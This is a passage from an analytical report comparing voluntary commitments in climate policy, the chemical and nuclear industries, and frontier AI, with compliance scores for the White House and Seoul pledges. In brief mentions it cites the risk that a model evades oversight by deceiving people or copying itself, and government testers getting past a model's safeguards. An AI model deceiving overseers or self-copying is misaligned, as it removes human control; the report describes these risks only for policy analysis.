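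Global emissions have nevertheless grown more slowly since Paris, averaging 0.8% a year since 2016 compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The pledges may deserve some of the credit. Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues write in *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (2021) that Paris and similar agreements helped to speed up cuts that were cheap or had side benefits, such as cleaner air. But solar capacity grew seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, and falling prices would have encouraged some of that growth even without the pledges. The clearest evidence is for domestic policies, including carbon taxes, which companies must pay whatever led their government to introduce them. UNEP reviewed more than 220 policy evaluations and found that carbon taxes and emissions trading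 were associated with emissions 5% to 13% lower than they would otherwise have been.

### Why compliance rates mislead

A high compliance rate can mean that the targets were easy, because parties choose targets partly according to what they expect to achieve anyway. Every remaining member of Kyoto complied, while most large economies are missing their Paris targets, but this does not by itself show that Kyoto worked better.

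| | Change expected without a pledge | Pledge | Actual change | Kept its pledge | Effect of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 10% fall | 8% fall | 10% fall | Yes | None |
| Country Y | 5% rise | 20% fall | 12% fall | No | 17 percentage points |

Country X has the better record of keeping its pledge, even though that pledge changed nothing and Country Y made a large cut that it would not otherwise have made before breaking its own.

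Some real pledges resemble Country X's. The six G20 members likely to meet their 2030 targets are China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. Russia and Türkiye submitted new pledges in 2025 that appeared weaker than their existing energy policies, and analysts called China's new target easily achievable, according to The Nation Thailand. India's target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so India can meet it while its total emissions rise. If a target would allow more emissions than current policies are expected to produce, Climate Action Tracker uses the lower figure in its projections.

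Countries also choose whether to take part. Those that expect to miss their targets have the most reason to stay out or to leave, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, and their absence raises the compliance rate among the remaining members. A fair test would compare how conduct changed in members and in similar non-members. The Paris Agreement has almost no comparison group because nearly every country joined.

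### Which climate pledges experts believe

If compliance is a poor measure, expert judgement may help separate serious pledges from empty ones. In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked more than 800 climate policy experts, including people who had taken part in the negotiations, how ambitious various countries' pledges were and how likely those countries were to keep them.

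The experts thought that countries with more ambitious pledges were also more likely to keep them, and European countries did well on both counts. The quality and stability of a country's political institutions helped to explain its credibility. A government can credibly promise more if it can pass climate laws and expect its successors to keep them. The American reversal shows how quickly a pledge can lose its value when the next government opposes it.

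These are opinions about future conduct, and experts may trust countries with good reputations. The finding also contrasts with Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game, in which students who pledged a lot sometimes gave almost nothing. The students had no laws or institutions to hold them to a promise, whereas governments differ greatly in how strongly theirs bind them. For an AI company, the equivalent question is who inside it could stop its leaders from abandoning a threshold once it became expensive.

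### Responsible Care, a common code without sanctions

Chemical companies had a strong shared reason to improve their conduct after December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's main trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of general principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and preparing for emergencies.

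The association set the target for all members. But the codes prescribed management practices and set no limit on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which did not publish individual results. The association had no record of expelling companies for poor performance.

Outsiders could still measure pollution because US law has, since 1987, required larger industrial plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox (2000) used these reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to test whether Responsible Care had changed its members' conduct.

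Their data covered 1987 to 1996, so they could observe companies before and after the programme began. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since some chemicals do far more harm per kilogram than others. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected for a plant of its size in the same industry, so that large companies would not look worse simply because they made more chemicals. Finally, they combined the results for all the plants each company owned.

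Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. The whole industry was reducing its releases during these years, so members could truthfully advertise their progress even though non-members did at least as well.

King and Lenox saw this as evidence of free-riding. Members benefited from Responsible Care's reputation whether or not they cut their own pollution, and customers and neighbours had trouble telling which members were making an effort. Membership could even attract companies with something to hide.

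Companies chose whether to join the association, which weakens the comparison. Members may have faced higher costs that the data did not capture, or reported their releases more completely. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later used a different method and reached a harsher conclusion. It compared similar plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Plants in the sample cut pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

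The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that participation made accidents considerably less likely. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A company has a private reason to follow a code that protects it from its own mistakes, as in the payoff table where an accident ruins the careless firm.

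Responsible Care also seems to have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies' share prices less after the industry introduced the programme. The code apparently reassured investors, although the pollution data gave them little reason for confidence. A code that works this way can weaken the shared incentive that led companies to create it.

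### What third-party certification added

In the early 2000s, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, replaced self-assessment with independent audits. Members had to hire auditors to certify their management systems at headquarters and at a sample of plants, and the association began to publish performance figures for individual companies. These changes made it harder for a company to claim that it followed the code while doing nothing.

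Under certification, an auditor could confirm that a company had a system for setting goals, training staff and correcting faults, but the company could pass without cutting its pollution to any particular level. The company also chose and paid its auditor. The data in the studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end in 1996 and 2001 respectively, before certification began, so they cannot show whether auditing improved the programme.

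### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators built a much more demanding system. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck and operators made a series of errors. Within the year, the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running plants and check whether operators met them, and every utility joined.

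Every two years or so, an INPO team visited each plant for about two weeks. It included experienced staff from other utilities, who could recognise poor practice that an outsider might miss. The team watched operators in the control room, followed maintenance work, questioned managers and compared what it saw with INPO's standards. It then discussed its findings with the utility's chief executive, and INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

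According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of the institute, the utilities' chief executives then met each year behind closed doors, where they learned how one another's plants had performed. A chief executive with a poor grade had to face the people whose own businesses his plant endangered, but neighbours and customers did not see the grades.

Several arrangements gave the reviews force:

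- **A shared fate.** Another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, all operators must also help to pay for an accident whose costs exceed the responsible operator's insurance.
- **Insurance.** The utilities own a mutual company that insures their plants against damage, and it takes INPO's evaluations into account when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner more to insure.
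- **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, inspects them and can order them to close. Its staff can read INPO's reports.

These pressures worked together, but slowly, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little success. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board of directors that its senior management was part of the problem, and the company's top two executives left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's authority depended on the threat of government action.

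#### Results and objections

American reactors became much more reliable over the following two decades. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often begin with a fault or an operator's mistake, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, according to industry figures.

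INPO's share of this improvement is uncertain because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Market reforms played a part too. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked the sale and consolidation of reactors to a 10% increase in operating performance. Because every American operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with similar non-members, as King and Lenox did. Better output is also an imperfect measure of safety, though plants that rarely break down are usually well run.

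Secrecy is the main objection to INPO. Defenders of the secrecy argue that operators speak more openly when their admissions won't be published. Public-interest campaigners sued for access to reports that INPO had given the regulator. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them, so people living near a reactor had to trust reviewers from the same industry.

That trust has sometimes been misplaced. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel for years. By the time workers discovered the cavity in 2002, only a thin steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water. Neither INPO's reviews nor the commission's inspections caught the problem in time. The owner had asked to postpone the inspection that led to the discovery so that the plant could keep running.

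### Conditions that frontier AI shares and lacks

| Regime | Who set the target | Who could see performance | What happened to laggards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Countries, through a treaty | Everyone | A penalty they could avoid by leaving |
| Paris | Each country | Everyone | Criticism |
| Responsible Care before certification | The trade association | Everyone, for reported releases; the association, for self-assessments | Little or nothing |
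| American nuclear operators | INPO and its members | Other operators, the insurer and the regulator | Peer pressure, higher premiums and possible closure |
| Frontier AI in late 2026 | Mostly each developer | Evaluators with access, and the public in part | Mostly criticism |

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, and their fates are partly linked because one developer's accident could damage them all. Chemical companies' fates were also linked after the Bhopal disaster, but members of their voluntary code did not cut pollution faster than non-members.

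AI developers have no insurance arrangements like those that made nuclear operators pay for one another's carelessness. In the United States, where most of them are based, no agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The White House accord relies on outside auditors and internal controls, so it is closer to Responsible Care after that program introduced certification than to INPO.

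Measurement is also harder for AI. The law required American chemical plants to report their releases in a common unit, but AI developers still lack an agreed scale. Evaluators of a new model have to discover what it can do, while nuclear reviewers were judging how well people ran a familiar type of machine.

Competition may be the hardest condition to change. In INPO's early years, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer who visited another company's plant was not inspecting a rival. In its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO, but warned that they competed with one another and would worry about trade secrets and antitrust law. These worries are acute for AI developers, because a visiting engineer could learn how a rival trains its models.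 Anthropic's outside evaluators avoid this problem because they do not work for competitors, but rival developers then lack the knowledge to press a laggard to improve, as nuclear executives do with one another.

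## What companies did after signing common pledges

AI companies have signed two broad common pledges with governments, one at the White House in 2023 and one in Seoul in 2024. No public database tracks their conduct the way the Toxics Release Inventory tracks chemical pollution, so researchers have judged compliance mainly from what the companies publish.

### The eight White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In the September version of the text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promise to:

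1. have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by employees;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests;
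7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The text has no deadline. The companies intended to follow it until laws covering substantially the same issues took effect.

The July version was also narrow, because its duties tied to particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This brought in smaller developers but still left out cheap or specialised models that were weaker than their maker's best.

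Other clauses left companies a good deal of discretion. The companies had to publish tests of dangerous capabilities only where disclosure would be responsible. They also promised "generally" to protect children and advance privacy, but the pledge set no standard for either.

### What Seoul added

The Seoul text repeats all eight White House promises as current best practice and adds eight more, according to AGORA's copy. Signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds, explain their safeguards, and decide in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold. They also promised to keep improving these methods, give staff the responsibility and resources to apply them, report publicly on progress, and explain the role of outsiders.

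Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This part of the pledge was easy to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published one.

The rest is harder to enforce. The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, defined as those at least as capable as the most advanced models, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that none of its models qualify. Each company also judges for itself whether its safeguards keep the remaining risk below its thresholds. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but it should still share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

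Companies may also change their approach, provided they publish their reasons, but it can be hard to tell whether they have done so. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, reports that Anthropic removed a commitment on deleting model weights. Anthropic had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but it did not mention this one.

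### Scoring the White House signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House pledge. The paper divides the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on its wording, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats.

A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Scoring at random with the same proportions of 1s and 0s would have produced agreement about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement.

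Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
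| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its summary reports an average of 17% and lists 11 companies at zero, including Palantir. Its detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. Protection of model weights is the weakest area with either figure.

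### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find enough published evidence. It does not show that the company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require publication.

Companies' silence is easiest to excuse when it concerns how they protect model weights, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. A company that scored zero may therefore have had good security. But at least one company earned each of the three points, so companies can disclose something without giving much away.

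A company that pays outsiders to report flaws wants them to know about it, so most of the eight companies that scored zero on such rewards probably had no scheme for their AI systems. Salesforce claimed credit for its existing rewards programme, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because the company did not specify that the programme covered AI.

Failing to publish a report breaches the public reporting commitment. The White House text also commits companies to disclose their red-teaming procedures in the same reports, although Wang and colleagues treat public reporting as the only commitment that required disclosure. It is therefore harder to attribute the low red-teaming score to companies doing the work without disclosing it. However, both duties applied only to new models within the pledge's scope, so a company that released none had nothing to report.

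Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for identifying AI-generated content, but many of them had nothing to identify because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. All 16 earned a point for joining an AI safety forum because they belonged to the same US government consortium. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

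A journalist's survey for MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues discuss, reached similar conclusions using a different method. Six of the first seven signatories described what they had done in the year after signing. The survey found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

### Whether the low scorers were free-riding

The scores seem to fit free-riding, because a core of companies did much more than the rest. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at frontier developers, scored higher than every non-member. Early signatories also did better than later ones.

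These two patterns are almost the same. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were also the Forum's six members.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, Forum member | 6 | 74% |
| Signed July 2023, not a member (Inflection) | 1 | 37% |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |

Inflection signed early but scored below the September average, which suggests that early signing alone doesn't explain the difference. But Inflection was an unusual case because most of its staff had moved to Microsoft in early 2024. Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the scoring period, while the other companies had more than 15.

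Forum membership may have helped. The association publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But its members were already the largest American developers or the ones closest to the frontier. They had more staff to test models and write reports, and the commitments suited their business. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored well because its existing practices better matched the pledge. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that signing changed what companies did.

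A fairer test of free-riding would use a duty that clearly applied to companies outside the Forum. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five, all Forum members, published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI also make models, but none of them met that standard. Some may have had no new model within the pledge's scope, but the difference between the two kinds of disclosure suggests that companies were more willing to publish what helped their business.

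Even this doesn't show that they were relying on others' restraint. A small developer might skip an evaluation because it lacks the expertise or thinks its model is harmless, and it would then have done the same if nobody else had signed. To identify free-riding, researchers would need evidence that a company did less because it expected others to do more.

### The case for targeted commitments

Wang and colleagues think the White House was wrong to give such different companies essentially the same duties. Securing model weights matters greatly for a company that trains frontier models, but much less for one that mainly builds products with other companies' models. The White House acknowledged in its text that responsibilities differ but didn't specify which companies had which duties.

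Poor fit explains only part of the low score for weight protection. The six Forum members all train large models, yet they earned eight of their 18 possible points (44%). The promise fits Meta, which earned no points, less well than the others because it covers only unreleased weights, and Meta has published the weights of many of its models.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. They cite a 2024 White House pledge on sexual images made or shared without consent, under which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

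This seems to conflict with Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, in which most negotiations over tailored commitments failed. But duties based on a company's role would need only a few sets of rules, which makes them more like the burden-sharing formula in Kesternich and colleagues' experiment. A company might still dispute its role. For example, a firm that adapts another developer's model could claim to be a customer instead of a developer.

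Better targeting would not help much if the duties stayed vague. Wang and colleagues also want each commitment to state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Companies could then publish a report after, say, six months on what they had done for each promise. They praise a web page on which Anthropic matches its commitments to its actions, though they do not treat the company's claims there as proof of compliance.

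Without such a standard, companies and outsiders can disagree in good faith about whether a company has complied. For instance, Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, bringing the number of signatories to 20. They were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, according to MLex (2025).

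METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories in early 2025. By December 2025, the number had risen to 12, according to METR's comparison of the policies.

| When the framework appeared | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company signed | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Magic |
| After it signed, by early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | – |
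| Later in 2025 | – | Nvidia |
| None by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.ai |

Ten of the 16 original signatories had published something by early 2025, if xAI's draft counts. That draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on monitoring by the watchdog group The Midas Project. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late.

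IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a framework for managing severe risks.

The six original signatories that had no framework in early 2025 still had none in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories without one in November 2025, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. The other five were from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

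Missing the deadline had few visible consequences. When a member of the British parliament asked in July 2025 how the government was ensuring that signatories kept their word, the minister Feryal Clark replied that it expected them to "stand by their agreements". She added that the UK's AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Under the accountability test in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), outsiders must be able to observe conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. The Seoul commitments partly meet the first condition, but they create no body that could demand explanations or impose consequences.

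Forum members again did better than the rest. All six published a framework, compared with four of the ten other original signatories. The companies without one were mostly further from the frontier, so their failure to publish probably mattered less for catastrophic risk than the same failure by OpenAI or Google would have. Still, the text did not exempt them by name, and they could have declined to sign.

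### How the frameworks compare with the Seoul text

Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the pledge, because the Seoul text also specifies much of what the framework should contain. METR's comparison of the 12 published policies gives a rough idea of how many include that content.

| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
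| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Accountability | 12 | – |

Only six of the 20 signatories had all of the first three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other policies don't necessarily break the Seoul commitments, because the commitments let a company base its thresholds on estimated risk or the quality of its safeguards instead of capabilities. But every signatory promised that, in the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model it could not make safe enough, and a framework without conditions for stopping doesn't specify when that promise would apply.

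METR recorded whether each element was present, without grading it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so these scores do not directly measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. A company could keep every promise and still score badly, but some of the findings are relevant to what companies promised. Signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had breached a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no explanation of how to measure them. Signatories also promised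 to assign clear responsibilities, but seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several companies judged risk relative to competitors' practices, which could let standards fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its seven reviewers share that concern, as noted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They gave these grades for safety frameworks:

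| Company | Signed at Seoul | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D− |
| Alibaba | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F |

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable objection to some measures of how a company controls its products, but a weaker defence against a poor grade for a safety framework, because a developer could still test a model and set a threshold before releasing the weights.

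### Whether signing changed conduct

As with climate targets, good compliance would not by itself show that signing changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues did not score what companies were doing before they signed. Their automated search also covered actions from the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn points for something it had already done. Much of the industry's work on labelling AI-generated content began even earlier. Adobe and Microsoft helped found the main standards group in 2021.

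A stronger study would compare how signatories and similar non-signatories changed, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. But almost every leading Western AI developer signed, so there are few non-signatories to compare them with.

The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a crude comparison of signers and non-signers. Zhipu, which signed at Seoul, and Alibaba, which did not, both received a D− for their frameworks. Mistral, a signatory, received an F, as did DeepSeek, which had not signed. The grades don't suggest that signing made much difference among the weaker performers, but two pairs are too few to settle the question, especially as Chinese companies including DeepSeek have made similar commitments at home.

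The best before-and-after evidence concerns the publication of frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) counted four companies with a framework, only three of them Seoul signatories. Those three had published theirs before the summit, so the pledge can't explain those frameworks. By early 2025, ten of the 16 original signatories had a framework or a draft. The timing suggests that the pledge's deadline prompted at least some companies to publish, or to publish sooner.

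The Seoul deadline explains the rush of new frameworks in early 2025 better than law, the main rival explanation. The European Union's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and companies knew that more detailed obligations were coming, but most of the new frameworks appeared before the EU finished its code of practice in July 2025 and before California passed its law that September. Law may explain more of what came later, including xAI's full version, which appeared the month the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect. The institute's full report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), links more recent updates by five developers to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

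Magic also published a framework months before it signed the pledge, which shows that a company could adopt the practice without signing. Magic may have been copying Anthropic and OpenAI, or preparing to join.

A new document can change conduct if staff have to follow it, but none of these studies compared what companies did with their models before and after signing. That comparison would require records of how long each company tested its models, how often it delayed a release and what it fixed as a result. Public documents rarely include these details, so a company that wanted to prove its pledge had mattered would have to open its internal records.

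## What governments did after promising shared risk thresholds

At the same summit where companies promised safety frameworks, governments promised to work out together when the risk from an AI model becomes severe. By December 2026 they had not agreed on any threshold.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The promise grew out of the first international summit on AI safety, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) along with the European Union. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They promised much less on policy, agreeing that each country would develop its own and that their approaches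 might differ.

Governments began discussing risk thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement on the second, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' session but did not join their agreement.

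The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement does not specify how much help would be too much, or which test would detect it.

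The ministers also worded their statement cautiously, acknowledging that they had a role in identifying thresholds, together with companies, academics and civil society. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, said in its press release that countries would develop proposals over the coming months and discuss them before the next summit in France.

### Paris and Delhi

Governments had still not agreed on a shared risk threshold when the AI Action Summit opened in Paris in February 2025. France had widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and access to the technology. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul but set no limits on risk.

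The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The statement contained no risk threshold, so neither government was rejecting one.

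India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, which dealt mainly with access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. This time the United States and Britain signed. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China | Thresholds for severe risk |
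|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | A role in identifying them |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |

All three governments signed only the texts that left thresholds out.

### A threshold nobody set

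Governments have not agreed on a shared threshold, so none has broken one. Such a threshold might, for example, bar developers from releasing a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen unless certain safeguards are in place. A government would break it by letting a company release such a model without those safeguards.

Governments failed to finish the preparatory work. The closest thing to a result was a joint statement on risk assessment, which the AI safety institutes of several countries and the EU issued in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes agreed that assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other qualities. Those are sensible requirements for measuring risk, but they don't set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

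Governments haven't agreed on a limit, so the obstacles to agreement matter more than enforcement. Inspections or penalties might help if governments were breaking a limit they had agreed on.

One obstacle was that the burden would have fallen very unevenly. Most of the 27 countries had no frontier developer, and a strict threshold would have constrained American companies first. China was outside the agreement, so the United States would have restrained its own industry without any assurance that its main rival would do the same. The negotiators also had no agreed scale for making offers.

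Governments can set shared thresholds when somebody has the authority to decide. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The EU's member states gave the act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers' agreement in Seoul. There were 27 countries in each case, but the European Commission drafted the act, and no single member state could veto it.

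President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already set a different threshold in the United States. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American and European measures were both compulsory, and both used computing power because it is easier to measure than danger. They are therefore poor substitutes for the risk thresholds the ministers had in mind, though companies could at least tell whether a model exceeded the threshold.

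### What national institutes did

Governments did more through institutes that each designed for itself. After Bletchley, the British minister announced to Parliament the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test models and carry out research. The United States announced its own in the same week, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed. These measures were voluntary for governments, because no treaty required them to create institutes, and for developers, because no British or American law required them to let an institute test their models.

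Governments had poor access to models at first, and testing promises made at Bletchley went unkept. Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had jointly published pre-release tests of one model from each company. When testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. The institutes compared the models with earlier ones because they had no shared threshold to apply.

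Both institutes then changed their names and priorities. Days after the Paris summit, the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on crime and national security, including weapons and cyberattacks, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to handle voluntary testing with industry and assess foreign models.

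The testing continued under the new names. By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer during a session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is the company's own account, but it links a specific fix to a voluntary arrangement, and nobody can show such a link for the ministers' promise on thresholds.

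The national measures produced much more observable activity than the joint text, but it is less certain that they restrained developers. Neither institute can stop a release, and a developer that disliked the results could withdraw its cooperation. Activity is also easier to see in an organisation with staff and publications than in a diplomatic process, so the comparison somewhat overstates the difference.

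### What the declarations contributed

The summits and the institutes were partly linked. The British government used the Bletchley summit to launch its institute, and the summit encouraged other governments to do the same. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders at the Seoul summit commended the creation of such institutes and called for them to cooperate. Six months later the institutes formed an international network. Some governments might have built institutes anyway (the British one grew out of a task force that predated Bletchley), but the network would be hard to explain without the summits.

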